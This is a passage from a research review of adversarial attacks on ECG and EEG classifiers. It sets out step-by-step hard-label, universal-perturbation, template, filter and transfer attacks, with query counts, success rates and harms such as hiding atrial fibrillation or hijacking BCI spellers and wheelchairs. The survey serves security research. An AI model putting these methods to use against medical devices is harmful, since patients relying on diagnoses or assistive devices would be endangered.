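Computing speed shouldn't prevent an attacker from perturbing each recording. *ECGGuard* (2026) presents a small network that adds a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, to ECGs. It alters a 2.84-second segment in 11.47 milliseconds on a single processor thread and in 2.97 milliseconds on an RTX 4090, a fast desktop GPU. A network that generates attack perturbations instead of watermarks would do much the same kind of calculation. A chip inside a wearable device would presumably be slower than the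 desktop hardware used for these timings. Zhang and colleagues add a fixed template prepared in advance, which avoids both the prediction and the live computation.

### Finding a way in with labels alone

Without the model's parameters, an attacker can't compute gradients. Some query attacks estimate them from the model's scores, but Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli (2022) note in *Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* that most publicly available classifiers return only a final decision. A small change to the recording then usually doesn't visibly affect the output, because the label changes only when the recording crosses the decision boundary, the border between inputs with different labels.

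Lam, Quan and colleagues (2020), in *Hard-Label Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Deep Electrocardiogram Classifier*, deal with this by starting on the far side of the boundary. Suppose the attacker wants the model to label a patient's AF recording $x$ as normal. The attack begins with someone else's normal recording, which already has the right label but looks nothing like $x$. It then moves this candidate, $z$, towards $x$ for as long as the label allows:

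1. Draw random noise and smooth it. Remove whatever part of it points towards or away from $x$.
2. Use the rest to move the candidate sideways, to a point $z_o$ that is as far from $x$ as before.
3. Move a small fraction $\beta$ of the way towards the patient's recording: $z' = z_o + \beta\,(x - z_o)$.
4. Query the model with $z'$. If the label is still "normal", keep the new candidate. Otherwise, go back to the old one.

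The attack lengthens its steps when most of them succeed and shortens them when most fail. Moving straight towards $x$ would soon end at the boundary, so the attack also steps sideways, which lets the candidate move along the boundary to a point closer to the patient's recording.

The attack accepts only candidates that the model gives the target label, so it always has an ECG that misleads the model, but that ECG may not look like the patient's own. Lam and colleagues therefore counted a success only if a physician gave the altered and original recordings the same diagnosis while the model gave the target label. They attacked the same public network as Chen and colleagues, using ten pairs of recordings for each of the 12 combinations of original and target label. The attack succeeded on 98.3 per cent of the 120 pairs, compared with 100 per cent for Chen and colleagues' white-box attack.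 In both failures, the attack was trying to change the label from "other rhythm" to "too noisy".

In this experiment, the attacker saw only the label, yet the altered recordings were closer to the originals than those of the white-box attack. The average distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) was 10.9, compared with 28.5. For a normalised recording of 9,000 samples, these distances correspond to typical changes per sample of about 11 and 30 per cent of the signal's standard deviation. With the noise smoothed over 41 samples, or about 0.14 seconds, which Lam and colleagues had settled on, the smoothness score was also 16 per cent better.

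The black-box attack took an average of 31,564 queries per recording, about a hundred times the 300 iterations assumed for the white-box attack. The attacker's own computer does very little of the work, since it only has to draw noise, smooth it and add it up. The hard part is getting that many outputs from the victim model.

### Fewer queries, rougher signals

Nemoto and colleagues used a newer method, HopSkipJump, which gets more information from each round. It blends the candidate with the original recording and searches for the mixture at which the label changes, halving the range with each query. It then tries a batch of small random changes to that mixture, initially 100, and checks which ones keep the target label. It averages the results to estimate the direction that leads back into the target region, which gives the attacker a rough gradient from labels alone. The attack steps in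 that direction and begins the next round.

The attacked model was a copy of a well-known ECG network, with about 91 per cent accuracy on the 2017 competition data. The researchers stopped the attack at four query limits and measured how much the altered ECGs differed from the originals.

| Query limit | Recordings | Median distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
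| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

Nemoto and colleagues give no success rate, so their table can't be compared with the 98.3 per cent success rate reported by Lam and colleagues. Doubling the query limit from 2,500 to 5,000 hardly reduced the median distance, but at 15,000 it was less than half its value at 2,500. Nemoto and colleagues judged the closest examples practically indistinguishable from the originals. The median examples at the two lower limits had noticeable changes when seen side by side with the originals, while at the two higher limits a viewer might dismiss the changes as ordinary noise. These were the researchers' own impressions, and they leave a test with cardiologists to future work.

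In *ECG-ATK-GAN*, Hossain, Kamran and colleagues (2021) ran HopSkipJump on single heartbeats and found the results so noisy that they had no clear pattern. The attack starts with a recording that already gets the wrong label, so the attacker uses most of the queries to make that recording look like the right patient's.

The ECG query counts date from 2020 and 2022, and no newer ones seem to exist for ECG or EEG. Work on other data suggests that the number of queries depends heavily on the method. *FP-ZOO*, a 2025 paper on image classifiers, notes that the kind of boundary search Lam and colleagues used often needs hundreds of thousands of queries on images, while *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) reports that successful query attacks usually need hundreds to thousands. In *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, Park, Miller and McLaughlin (2024) used a surrogate model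 to guide the search. With budgets of only 100 and 250 queries, their attack succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods. An attacker today might therefore need far fewer than 31,564 queries for an ECG, but nobody appears to have tested this.

Attackers can also save queries by searching through fewer possibilities. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems* (2026) examines systems that recognise people by their EEG. Its attacker tries eight ready-made ways of distorting a recording and increasingly favours those that bring the system's score closer to acceptance without changing the signal much. The attack therefore needs access to the system's scores, not just its labels. If a system already accepts most impostors' unaltered recordings, none of the eight distortions improves on leaving the recording alone, so a real attacker would not need to compute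 a perturbation.

### What would a real service allow?

The 31,564 queries in the attack by Lam and colleagues are not especially many if we count only the service's response time. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) describes a cloud platform that analyses a 10-second ECG segment in a fraction of a second on an ordinary server processor. At an assumed half a second per query, the attack would take about 4.4 hours. Sending queries in parallel wouldn't shorten this much, because each candidate depends on the answer to the one before. HopSkipJump, by contrast, can send each batch of random changes together.

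The calculation assumes that the service accepts files as fast as it can process them. If every query had to go through a device that records for 30 seconds, the same attack would take 11 days of continuous recording. With a limit of 100 recordings a day for each patient, it would take more than ten months. At that limit, an attack that needed only 1,000 queries would take ten days. These limits are hypothetical, since there seems to be no published figure for what a commercial ECG service permits.

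Nemoto and colleagues suggest that services identify patients and limit how often each one can submit a recording, or charge a fee. They warn that an attacker could spread the queries over several accounts, and that strict limits or fees could shut out the patients that cheap automatic diagnosis is meant to help. Still, hardly any patient needs thousands of ECG readings, so a service could set its limit well above normal use and well below what these attacks required.

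A query limit on the server does not stop an attacker who has the classifier on their own device and can query it for hours. An insurer's fraud check may never show the sender a label, which would leave the search with no output to use. For a live speller with a 1.25-second window, this kind of search is too slow to run while the user is typing, however many queries the service allows. The attacker would have to run the queries beforehand on other recordings and hope that the resulting perturbation also works on the new one.

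## Can one perturbation be prepared in advance and reused?

An attacker who cannot delay a live signal must compute the perturbation in advance, so it has to work on recordings that do not exist yet. Researchers call a perturbation universal if it misleads a classifier on many recordings unchanged. In the best cases, universal perturbations for ECG and EEG classifiers succeed on more than 90 per cent of new recordings. But reuse usually requires a larger perturbation, and in the newest ECG work it is large enough to see.

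### One perturbation for many recordings

For a single recording, the attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most. A universal attack raises the average loss over $n$ recordings:

$$\max_{v}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+v),\,y_i\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |v_j|\le\epsilon \text{ for every sample } j.$$

Every term uses the same perturbation $v$ with a different recording $x_i$. The attacker can solve for $v$ much as in PGD, by computing a gradient for each recording, averaging the gradients, taking a step and clipping the result. A change that raises the loss for one patient and lowers it for another mostly cancels out in the average, so the changes that remain in $v$ are those that work on most patients.

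A single perturbation can work on every patient in the toy ECG classifier because the classifier multiplies each of the 9,000 samples by a fixed weight. A perturbation that matches the signs of those weights adds 0.9 to every patient's score. But it moves every score towards AF, so it can't also make AF recordings look normal. Its amplitude is also fixed, although a recording whose score is 0.3 below the threshold needs only a third of it, and one that is 1.2 below needs a third more. An attacker who computes a new perturbation for each recording can use just enough, whereas a universal perturbation has to be large enough for the most resistant recording it is meant to change. In a neural network, the slopes also differ between recordings, so part of the perturbation doesn't help on any one of them.

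### An ECG perturbation that tolerates a late start

A prepared perturbation can still fail if it is mistimed. For example, if it works by adding a small bump just before each heartbeat but starts 0.3 seconds late, the bumps land elsewhere and may have no effect. Chen and colleagues designed a second version of their attack for cases where someone sends interference to an ECG device without knowing exactly when the recording began. However, they ran all their tests on stored digital recordings, so the results are also relevant to digital attacks.

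Their method makes the uncertainty part of the optimisation. In outline, it repeats these steps:

1. Convert the current perturbation into frequencies, set everything below 0.05 hertz and at 50 or 60 hertz to zero, as an ECG device's own filter would, and convert it back.
2. Slide the filtered perturbation along the recording by a random amount.
3. Add it to the recording and compute how probable the network considers the target label.
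4. Adjust the perturbation to make the target label more probable, then start again with new random shifts.

Written with the shift on the perturbation, as in the tests, the attack minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[D(T_s h(\delta))\big] + c\cdot\mathbb{E}_s\big[-\log P(\text{target}\mid x+T_s h(\delta))\big],$$

where $h$ is the filter, $T_s$ shifts the perturbation by $s$ samples, $\mathbb{E}_s$ is the average over random shifts, and $D$ again measures how conspicuous the change is.

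With ten possible shifts, for example, one perturbation might give the target label a probability of 0.99 at the perfect shift and 0.01 at the other nine. Its average loss is $(0.01 + 9 \times 4.61)/10 \approx 4.1$. Another might give the target label a probability of only 0.7, but at all ten shifts, so its average loss is 0.36. Minimising the average loss therefore favours the second perturbation, even though it is worse when the timing is perfect.

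Chen and colleagues set both a minimum and a maximum size for the perturbation. They reasoned that ECGs with the same label share a common pattern, so a large enough perturbation would also work on other people's recordings. They do not state either limit in millivolts.

To test this, they made ten perturbations for each of the 12 combinations of original and target label, each from a single recording and covering the full 30 seconds. They passed each perturbation through either the filter from the optimisation or a combination of filters common in ECG devices, then added it to 100 randomly chosen recordings with the same original label, using 200 random shifts. The average success rate was between 97.45 and 100 per cent for every combination of labels with either type of filtering. It was lowest for turning "too noisy" into "normal", and was 99.97 per cent for turning AF into "normal" with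 the filter from the optimisation.

Each of these perturbations is universal only within one label. Someone who wants to hide a patient's AF has to know that the classifier would otherwise report AF, and use the perturbation that turns AF into "normal". That shouldn't be hard for a doctor or an insider who already knows the diagnosis.

Chen and colleagues tried perturbations of six lengths between 5 and 30 seconds, and for most combinations the success rate dropped considerably as the perturbation got shorter. It hardly dropped when the target was "other rhythm", probably because that label covers so many different traces. It also dropped relatively slowly when the target was AF, and they suggest that this is because the network labels a whole recording as AF if one part of it looks like AF. A perturbation of a few seconds might therefore be enough to cause a false alarm, while hiding real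 AF probably takes one that covers most of the recording.

### An EEG classifier stuck on one answer

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of making a universal perturbation for EEG, using the same three networks and three tasks as Zhang and Wu. The older way builds on DeepFool, a method that estimates the smallest change needed to move a recording across the decision boundary. The attacker goes through the training trials one by one and, whenever the current perturbation fails, uses DeepFool to estimate the smallest addition that would make it succeed. But an addition that helps with one trial can undo the effect on an earlier one.

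Their own method, total loss minimisation, optimises the average loss over all the training trials, as in the formula above. It was usually more effective than the DeepFool version. On the P300 task, it lowered ShallowCNN's balanced accuracy from 75 to 51 per cent, while the DeepFool version lowered it to 62. Both methods limited the perturbation's amplitude to 0.2 on the normalised EEG. Random noise with the same limit usually had little effect, though it lowered EEGNet's accuracy on motor imagery from 61 to 48 per cent.

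The universal perturbation cut EEGNet's balanced accuracy on P300 from 79 to 50 per cent. Zhang and Wu's attack, which could flip each trial's label separately, had cut it to 22 per cent. The universal perturbation pushed nearly every trial to the same label, "this is the image the user is waiting for". Giving every trial that label is right for all of one class and wrong for all of the other, and balanced accuracy averages the two classes, so the result is 50 per cent. Only one image in six was the one the user was waiting for, so EEGNet labelled about 17 per cent of all trials correctly.

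A classifier that always gives the answer an attacker has chosen can be dangerous. Liu and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair that interprets every command as "go forward". In their targeted tests, 83 to 100 per cent of trials received the chosen label. Some would have received it anyway, but the perturbation raised the share of motor imagery trials that EEGNet labelled "feet" from 15 to 99.9 per cent. The attacker had the model in these tests, but would not need earlier recordings of the victim, because the test trials came from people whose EEG was not in the training data.

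Reuse required a larger perturbation here too. The limit of 0.2 is four times the limit Zhang and Wu used for motor imagery, if both teams scaled the data the same way. But not all of that size was needed. On P300, the EEG was about 5.5 times as large as EEGNet's universal perturbation, and about 11 times as large when the optimisation also penalised size. With that penalty, the three networks' average accuracy under attack barely changed, from 17.2 to 17.9 per cent.

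Liu and colleagues also tested attackers with less control. Some of their perturbations cover only some channels and part of the trial. They placed these at random positions during optimisation, which gives the same kind of tolerance as the random shifts for ECG. The perturbations worked at random positions in new trials, but less well with fewer channels or a shorter duration. Adding an identical signal to every channel was much less effective than controlling each channel separately. It lowered EEGNet's balanced accuracy on P300 only to 66 per cent and left ShallowCNN's accuracy on motor imagery at 74 per cent.

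*Generative Perturbation Network for Universal Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2023) presents another way to produce universal perturbations, a network that generates them for both targeted and untargeted attacks.

### Templates that choose a letter

Zhang and colleagues used perturbations prepared in advance, which they call templates, to make BCI spellers type letters of the attacker's choice. Like most working spellers, these used an older design than neural networks, with one step to extract features from the EEG and another to classify them.

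Zhang and colleagues made a template for the P300 speller, which flashes rows and columns of characters in turn. They took training responses to flashes that did not include the character the user wanted and, for each one, computed the direction of change that would make the classifier mistake it for a response to the wanted character. They scaled these directions to the same size, added them together, and kept the first 350 milliseconds and the frequencies from 0.1 to 15 hertz.

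A single template works for all 36 characters, because its timing determines which one is typed. To force a Z, the attacker adds the template each time the row or column containing Z flashes. The speller then detects the strongest responses for that row and column, whatever the user is looking at. In tests on two people, with 15 repetitions of each flash, the speller typed the attacker's character 95 per cent of the time for one and 91 per cent for the other. It typed the users' intended characters only 4 to 5 per cent of the time, down from more than 90. With five repetitions, the attacker's success rate fell to 83 and 71 per cent, because there were fewer chances to add the template.

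The attacker has to know exactly when each flash occurs. As Zhang and colleagues increased the template's delay, the attacker's success fell rapidly and the speller went back to producing the characters the user intended. A template that isn't synchronized with the flashes acts like random noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that hiding the flash timing might help protect P300 spellers.

The SSVEP speller, with its 40 flickering characters, coped much less well with a badly timed attack. It compares the EEG with reference waves at each character's frequency and picks the best match. Zhang and colleagues made one template per character for each user, choosing it to increase the match with that character's frequency over 40 training trials. The templates still worked fairly well after a delay, and a formula from trigonometry probably explains why. For a wave of frequency $f$ that arrives $\tau$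 seconds early or late,

$$\sin\big(2\pi f(t+\tau)\big)=\cos(2\pi f\tau)\,\sin(2\pi ft)+\sin(2\pi f\tau)\,\cos(2\pi ft).$$

The shifted wave is a mixture of a sine and a cosine at the same frequency. The speller's references include both, so the shifted wave matches them as well as the unshifted wave does.

The EEG was about 18 times as large as these templates. Across the eight users tested, the speller typed the attacker's character 80 per cent of the time on average. The rate was 100 per cent for three users and 17 per cent for one. That user could still type the intended character 78 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues selected these eight from 35 people because the speller worked best for them without an attack.

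Results varied even more among eight patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually paralyses the body, who used a P300 speller. The speller output the attacker's character 100 per cent of the time for one patient, 3 per cent for another and 55 per cent on average. The most resistant patient still spelled correctly 98 per cent of the time. The attack mostly failed for some users, although the 2026 review by Bagley and colleagues describes the templates as able to make both types of speller output any character the attacker chose. That description fits only the best cases. The templates also came from the victim's own EEG, and P300 templates hardly worked on other people.

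### A filter instead of added noise

An attacker can also reuse a rule for altering the signal. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the added perturbation with a fixed table of weights $W$ that mixes the EEG channels. Each new channel is mostly the old one plus small amounts of the others. For example, if $W$ adds 10 per cent of channel 2 to channel 1, and channel 1 is at 20 microvolts and channel 2 at −30, channel 1 becomes 17 microvolts.

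The altered signal is $Wx = x + (W-I)x$, where $I$ is the table that leaves every channel unchanged. The added part, $(W-I)x$, depends on the EEG itself, so a fixed filter produces a different perturbation for every trial. The filter also treats every instant the same way, so the attacker doesn't need to know when a trial starts. For the 22-channel motor imagery data, $W$ contains 484 numbers, while a perturbation by Liu and colleagues that covers the whole trial contains 5,632.

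Meng and colleagues find $W$ by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-L(f(Wx),y)+\alpha\,\lVert Wx-x\rVert^2_{\text{mean}}\big].$$

The first term rewards misclassification, and the second penalises the average squared change to the signal. A large $\alpha$ keeps the EEG close to the original but weakens the attack, so they search for the largest $\alpha$ that still reduces balanced accuracy to chance, which is 50 per cent with two labels and 25 per cent with four. The table compares the results with those of Liu and colleagues when the training and test trials come from the same person.

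| Task | Network | Universal perturbation (Liu and colleagues): clean → attacked (%) | Fixed filter (Meng and colleagues): clean → attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 79 → 50 | 81 → 48 |
| P300 | DeepCNN | 78 → 50 | 82 → 48 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 75 → 51 | 80 → 50 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 73 → 50 | 74 → 50 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 65 → 52 | 70 → 49 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 68 → 53 | 70 → 51 |
| Motor imagery | EEGNet | 61 → 25 | 66 → 25 |
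| Motor imagery | DeepCNN | 50 → 26 | 54 → 26 |
| Motor imagery | ShallowCNN | 74 → 25 | 69 → 25 |

The two attacks did almost equal damage. Accuracy under the filter clustered near chance partly because the search was designed to reach that level, so these results do not show the most harm a filter could do. Filters with small random weights barely affected the networks. Meng and colleagues judged the changes barely visible in their plots, but they didn't test whether other viewers would notice them. The attacker would have to alter the software that processes the EEG, but the filter could then run on every trial without further work.

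### How large must a universal ECG perturbation be?

The success rates that Chen and colleagues report for universal ECG perturbations seem to conflict with *SCAR*, a preprint from December 2025. According to *SCAR*, the usual limit of 10 microvolts is too small for a universal attack because heartbeats differ so much between people. Its attack allows changes of up to 100 microvolts in the limb leads and chest lead V1, and up to 200 microvolts in the other five chest leads.

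At each step, the method computes the gradient of the loss over many patients' recordings and smooths it by removing frequencies above 15 hertz and averaging over 25 samples (about 50 milliseconds). It then adds the smoothed step to the perturbation and clips each lead at its limit. The finished perturbation misled the network it was computed on for 82.46 per cent of recordings. A universal DeepFool attack with the same amplitude limits, smoothed only afterwards, reached 80.27 per cent. Smoothing during the optimisation therefore added little to the success rate on the source network, though it made a larger difference on one unseen network.

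The table shows how far the two ECG attacks differ.

| | Chen and colleagues | *SCAR* |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | One lead, from a hand-held device | Twelve leads |
| Labels | Three rhythm labels and "too noisy" | Diagnoses, including heart attack |
| One perturbation is meant for | Recordings with one known label | All recordings |
| Goal | One chosen wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Amplitude limit | Not stated in millivolts | 0.1 or 0.2 mV, depending on the lead |
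| Success on the attacked model | 97.45–100% | 82.46% |

The amplitude limit is probably the most important difference. Chen and colleagues required their perturbations to be large enough to work on other recordings, and their results don't show that 10 microvolts would have been enough. Their task was also easier in one respect, because each perturbation only had to work on recordings that started with the same label, while *SCAR* needed one perturbation for everyone.

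The success rate also depends on which recordings are counted. *SCAR*'s attack accepts any wrong label, but 90.2 per cent of its successes were labelled "myocardial infarction", or heart attack. Like the EEG networks, the classifier mostly gave one answer. A recording that already has that label cannot count as a success if the perturbation leaves the label unchanged. If a sixth of the recordings had it, for example, a perturbation that made the classifier label every ECG a heart attack would score only 83 per cent. Chen and colleagues avoided this ceiling by leaving out recordings that already had the target label.

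The evidence that 10 microvolts is too little is weaker than the claim suggests. *SCAR* gives no success rate for a universal attack at that limit. Its amplitude test varied the limit only on the five less restricted chest leads, from 0.02 to 0.60 millivolts, and kept the other leads at 0.1. Success with the 0.2 millivolt limit was over 90 per cent in this test but 82.46 per cent in the main results, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference. Universal ECG attacks plausibly need a lot of amplitude, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

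At 0.2 millivolts, the change is visible. The perturbation raises the ST segment, the stretch after the tall spike of each heartbeat, as a heart attack can. *SCAR* presents this as an advantage because a cardiologist might attribute the shape to disease rather than noise. But an evasion attack is supposed to leave the correct diagnosis unchanged. If a cardiologist would also diagnose a heart attack from the altered trace, the classifier has read a forged ECG correctly. The forgery could still support a false insurance claim, but this attack is closer to substituting another patient's ECG than to exploiting a flaw in the network. *SCAR* also reports that removing everything above 5 hertz makes the perturbation visually indistinguishable from the original, but does not report how often that version succeeds.

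### When is reuse worth the extra size?

Someone who alters a single stored ECG has little reason to use a universal perturbation, since one made for that recording is quick to compute and can be much smaller. A universal perturbation makes more sense if the attacker wants to alter thousands of files automatically or has to act before seeing the recording. But a doctor may look at the ECG later, and the universal perturbation's larger amplitude increases the risk of discovery. Reuse could also leave the same waveform in many patients' files, which might stand out to anyone who compared them.

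The trade-off is better for an attack on a live BCI, because often nobody inspects the EEG while someone is typing or steering, so a somewhat larger perturbation may go unnoticed. The victim will notice the wrong output, though, and Zhang and colleagues expect that most users would stop using a speller that kept typing the wrong letters. An ALS patient with no other way to communicate might be unable to explain the problem, and doctors could mistake the patient's silence for an inability to communicate. A single wrong command to a wheelchair at a dangerous moment could do harm before the user could react.

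## Do the attacks carry over to a model the attacker cannot see?

An attacker without a copy of the victim model can compute a perturbation on a surrogate model and hope it also misleads the victim. This has worked against both ECG and EEG classifiers, but success rates on the unseen model range from about 1 to 100 per cent. The rate depends largely on what the two models have in common, so an attacker who knows little about the victim can't predict it well.

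### Counting transfers

Suppose a surrogate and a victim both classify the same 900 recordings correctly. The attacker perturbs all 900 using only the surrogate. Of the perturbed recordings, 800 mislead the surrogate, and 450 of those 800 also mislead the victim. There are two ways to calculate the transfer rate:

$$\frac{450}{800}\approx 56\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{450}{900}=50\%.$$

The first figure applies to an attacker who checks each perturbed recording on the surrogate and uses only those that work there. The second is more useful to someone who has to alter one particular patient's recording. Neither figure includes perturbations that fail on the surrogate but mislead the victim. If 20 of the remaining 100 did so, the attack would mislead the victim on 470 of the 900 recordings, or 52 per cent.

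Many studies report the victim's loss of accuracy instead, which can hide many changed labels. In one of the motor imagery tests in *SW-ProxyCE*, random noise turned 14.8 per cent of a classifier's correct answers into errors. Its accuracy fell by only 0.4 percentage points, because the noise also turned nearly as many errors into correct answers. An attack with a 15 per cent transfer rate would do about as well as random noise against that classifier, so a transfer rate means little without this comparison.

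### Different architectures

Doctors who diagnose epilepsy sometimes look at coloured maps of the head that show the strength of each brain rhythm at each location. *Perturbing BEAMs* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) attacked four networks that detect seizures from such maps. The EEG came from 22 children at Boston Children's Hospital and was cut into five-second segments. Each second gave four maps, one per frequency band. Two of the networks had only convolutional layers, which detect local patterns in a map, and the other two also had recurrent layers, which track changes over time. All four classified 92 to 94 per cent of unaltered segments correctly.

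The attacker can't compute gradients through the conversion from EEG to maps. Yu and colleagues' dense attack therefore uses FGSM to compute a perturbation that changes every part of the maps. It then reads off the perturbation's value at each electrode, strengthens or weakens the rhythm there to match, and converts the result back into voltages. Their sparse attack makes changes at only a few electrodes and moments. It chooses these changes with an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidates and keeps the best. If a change exceeds the limit, the attack spreads the excess over the other electrodes.

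The surrogate was one of the networks with recurrent layers. Against the surrogate itself, at the largest amplitude tested, the dense attack succeeded on 37 per cent of segments and the sparse attack on 80 per cent. The table shows how often the attacks changed the labels of the other three networks.

| Network attacked | Dense attack computed on this network (%) | Dense attack computed on the surrogate (%) | Sparse attack computed on the surrogate (%) |
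|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, with max pooling | 80 | 32 | 60 |
| Convolutional, with convolution over time | 82 | 33 | 66 |
| With recurrent layers | 39 | 32 | 62 |

Across all the amplitudes in Yu and colleagues' results table, the largest drop in success between the surrogate and another network was 6 percentage points for the dense attack and 22 for the sparse attack. (Their text gives 5 and 26.) They conclude that the dense attack transfers better, which is true of the size of the drop. But the sparse attack still worked about twice as often on the victim network, which matters more to an attacker.

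The small fall in the dense attack's success rate is also misleading because the surrogate was itself hard to attack. An attacker with a copy of either convolutional network would have succeeded on about 80 per cent of segments, so not having one lowered the success rate by nearly 50 percentage points. At the smallest amplitude, the dense attack changed only 14 to 15 per cent of the other networks' labels, while random noise several times larger changed 12 to 16 per cent.

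In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested their speller templates on different classifiers. For the P300 speller, they replaced the second half of the system but kept the same type of filter in the first half. The attacker's average success across the eight patients with ALS fell from 55 to 38 per cent. It stayed at 100 per cent for one patient but dropped from 74 to 24 per cent for another.

Zhang and colleagues' templates for the SSVEP speller, whose characters flicker at different frequencies, worked better on the new classifier than on the one used to make them. The average success rate rose from 80 to 97 per cent, and the rate for the most resistant user rose from 17 to 90 per cent. Both classifiers match the EEG against waves at known frequencies, but the new one does this separately in several frequency bands. A plausible explanation is that a classifier better at finding a weak wave in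 the EEG is also better at finding the attacker's wave. Transfer between two such similar methods doesn't show that the templates would work on a neural network.

*SCAR* gives mixed results for ECG. Its universal perturbation and the comparison attack, which smoothed only at the end, did almost equally well on the surrogate, the convolutional network used to compute them. On a ResNet, a network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers, *SCAR*'s perturbation succeeded on 58.09 per cent of recordings and the comparison attack on only 16.60 per cent. An attacker who could test only on the surrogate would have had little reason to prefer one to the other.

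But smoothing during the optimisation didn't help on a third network, which combines convolutional layers with a transformer. There, *SCAR*'s perturbation succeeded 30.95 per cent of the time and the comparison attack's 34.78 per cent. This contradicts the preprint's claim that its method is more stable across all architectures. The preprint gives only one figure per network, so the large gap on the ResNet could partly be due to chance in how that ResNet was trained.

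### Different inputs, people and datasets

Whether an attack carries over can depend more on the form of the input than on the arrangement of the layers. Yu and colleagues also trained versions of their four networks that take the EEG voltages directly instead of maps. Perturbations made for the maps changed only 1 to 3 per cent of these networks' labels, even when the map and voltage networks had the same type of layers. The maps keep only the average strength of each rhythm in each second, so an attack on them need not disturb the finer detail that a network can learn from the voltages. The perturbations also did no better than random noise against networks that take the signal's frequencies as input.

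To get around this, Yu and colleagues combined the map perturbation with one made for networks that read voltages, while keeping the total distortion the same. The attack's success rate rose to between 11 and 64 per cent on the voltage networks and stayed about the same on the map networks. An attacker who doesn't know how the victim model processes EEG could cover both possibilities this way, but would need a good surrogate for each type of network.

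Zhang and colleagues found that SSVEP templates made from one person's EEG usually worked on another's, although three of the eight users were much more resistant than the rest. P300 templates almost never worked on another person. They leave the reason for this difference to future work. One likely factor is that an SSVEP is a wave at the frequency of the flickering character, which is the same for everyone, whereas a P300 response varies between people in shape, timing and location on the scalp.

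*SCAR* tested its perturbation on two other ECG collections. It succeeded on 29 and 35 per cent of their recordings, compared with 82 per cent on the original collection. The preprint doesn't say clearly whether it trained a new network on each collection or used the original network throughout, so it's unclear how much of the drop comes from the recordings and how much from the network. A perturbation made from one of the new collections succeeded on only 8.41 per cent of recordings from the other. *SCAR* suggests that noise in the collection made the network ignore small local changes, which left the attack less to exploit, but doesn't test this by adding or removing noise.

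Motion sensors don't measure physiological signals in the sense used here, but attacks on them are a useful comparison. In *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* (2024), Sah and Ghasemzadeh tested classifiers that recognise a wearer's activity from movement. They varied the model, the wearer, the sensor's position on the body and the dataset. Untargeted attacks usually transferred well, but the success of targeted attacks ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. Transfer fell sharply as the attacker's and target's data became less alike. Targeted attacks probably transfer less reliably because both models have to give the same chosen label, while an untargeted attack succeeds even if the models make different mistakes.

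An attacker who wants to make an unseen ECG classifier label atrial fibrillation as "normal" faces a harder task than most published transfer rates reflect. *SCAR* and Yu and colleagues both count any wrong label as a success. Seizure detection has only one possible wrong label, but *SCAR*'s ECG classifier has several.

### Training a surrogate on the victim's answers

An attacker who can query the victim model can train a surrogate on its outputs instead of guessing what a similar model would look like. Zhang and Wu adapted this approach from images to EEG in 2019. The attacker sends a small set of EEG trials to the victim and trains a surrogate on the labels it returns. The attacker then shifts each trial a fixed distance along the surrogate's gradient, sends the shifted trials to the victim for labeling, and retrains the surrogate on the combined set.

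The set doubles in each round. Starting from 200 trials, the attacker has sent 200 additional queries after one round, then 600, 1,400, 3,000 and 6,200 in total after five. Jiang, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tried to make better use of each query. Active learning means choosing the examples whose labels will teach a model the most. A trial far from the decision boundary teaches the surrogate little, since the surrogate probably knows its label already, so the method constructs trials close to the boundary:

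1. Pick two trials to which the victim has given different labels.
2. Ask the surrogate to label the point halfway between them. Replace whichever of the two trials has the same label with this midpoint.
3. Repeat ten times, which brings the pair about a thousand times closer together, on either side of the surrogate's boundary.
4. Step sideways from the final midpoint, in a random direction at right angles to the line between the two trials, so that the new trials don't all end up in one place.
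5. Send the resulting trial to the victim, add its answer to the training set, and retrain the surrogate.

Only the last step queries the target model. The halving in steps 2 and 3 runs on the surrogate instead. With four labels, the method does this for each of the six possible pairs.

Jiang and colleagues used the same three tasks and three networks as Zhang and Wu. The surrogate's training data started with EEG from one or two people who were not in the victim's training data. In one experiment, the attacker had the victim label 400 of these trials, then sent it another 400 that the attacker had constructed. With EEGNet as the victim and DeepCNN as the surrogate, the attack lowered the victim's accuracy on the P300 task from 74 to 41 per cent. The older method lowered it to 55 per cent with the same number of queries.

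That 13-point advantage shrinks to less than 5 points in balanced accuracy, which was 50.8 per cent with the new method and 55.6 per cent with the older one. Most P300 trials have the same label, so that label dominates plain accuracy. In one case at larger budgets, with EEGNet as both surrogate and victim, the new method did about as much damage on P300 with 3,000 queries as the older method did with 6,200.

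The table shows the victim's balanced accuracy after the active-learning attack, averaged over many splits of the people between attacker and victim. The number of queries varied with the available data but was the same for both methods.

| Task | Victim | Clean (%) | EEGNet surrogate (%) | DeepCNN surrogate (%) | ShallowCNN surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | EEGNet | 72.0 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 64.9 |
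| P300 | DeepCNN | 74.1 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 66.9 |
| P300 | ShallowCNN | 71.9 | 60.2 | 55.2 | 49.6 |
| ERN | EEGNet | 72.9 | 47.3 | 48.9 | 71.1 |
| ERN | DeepCNN | 72.7 | 55.1 | 53.3 | 70.9 |
| ERN | ShallowCNN | 71.5 | 70.5 | 69.3 | 59.4 |
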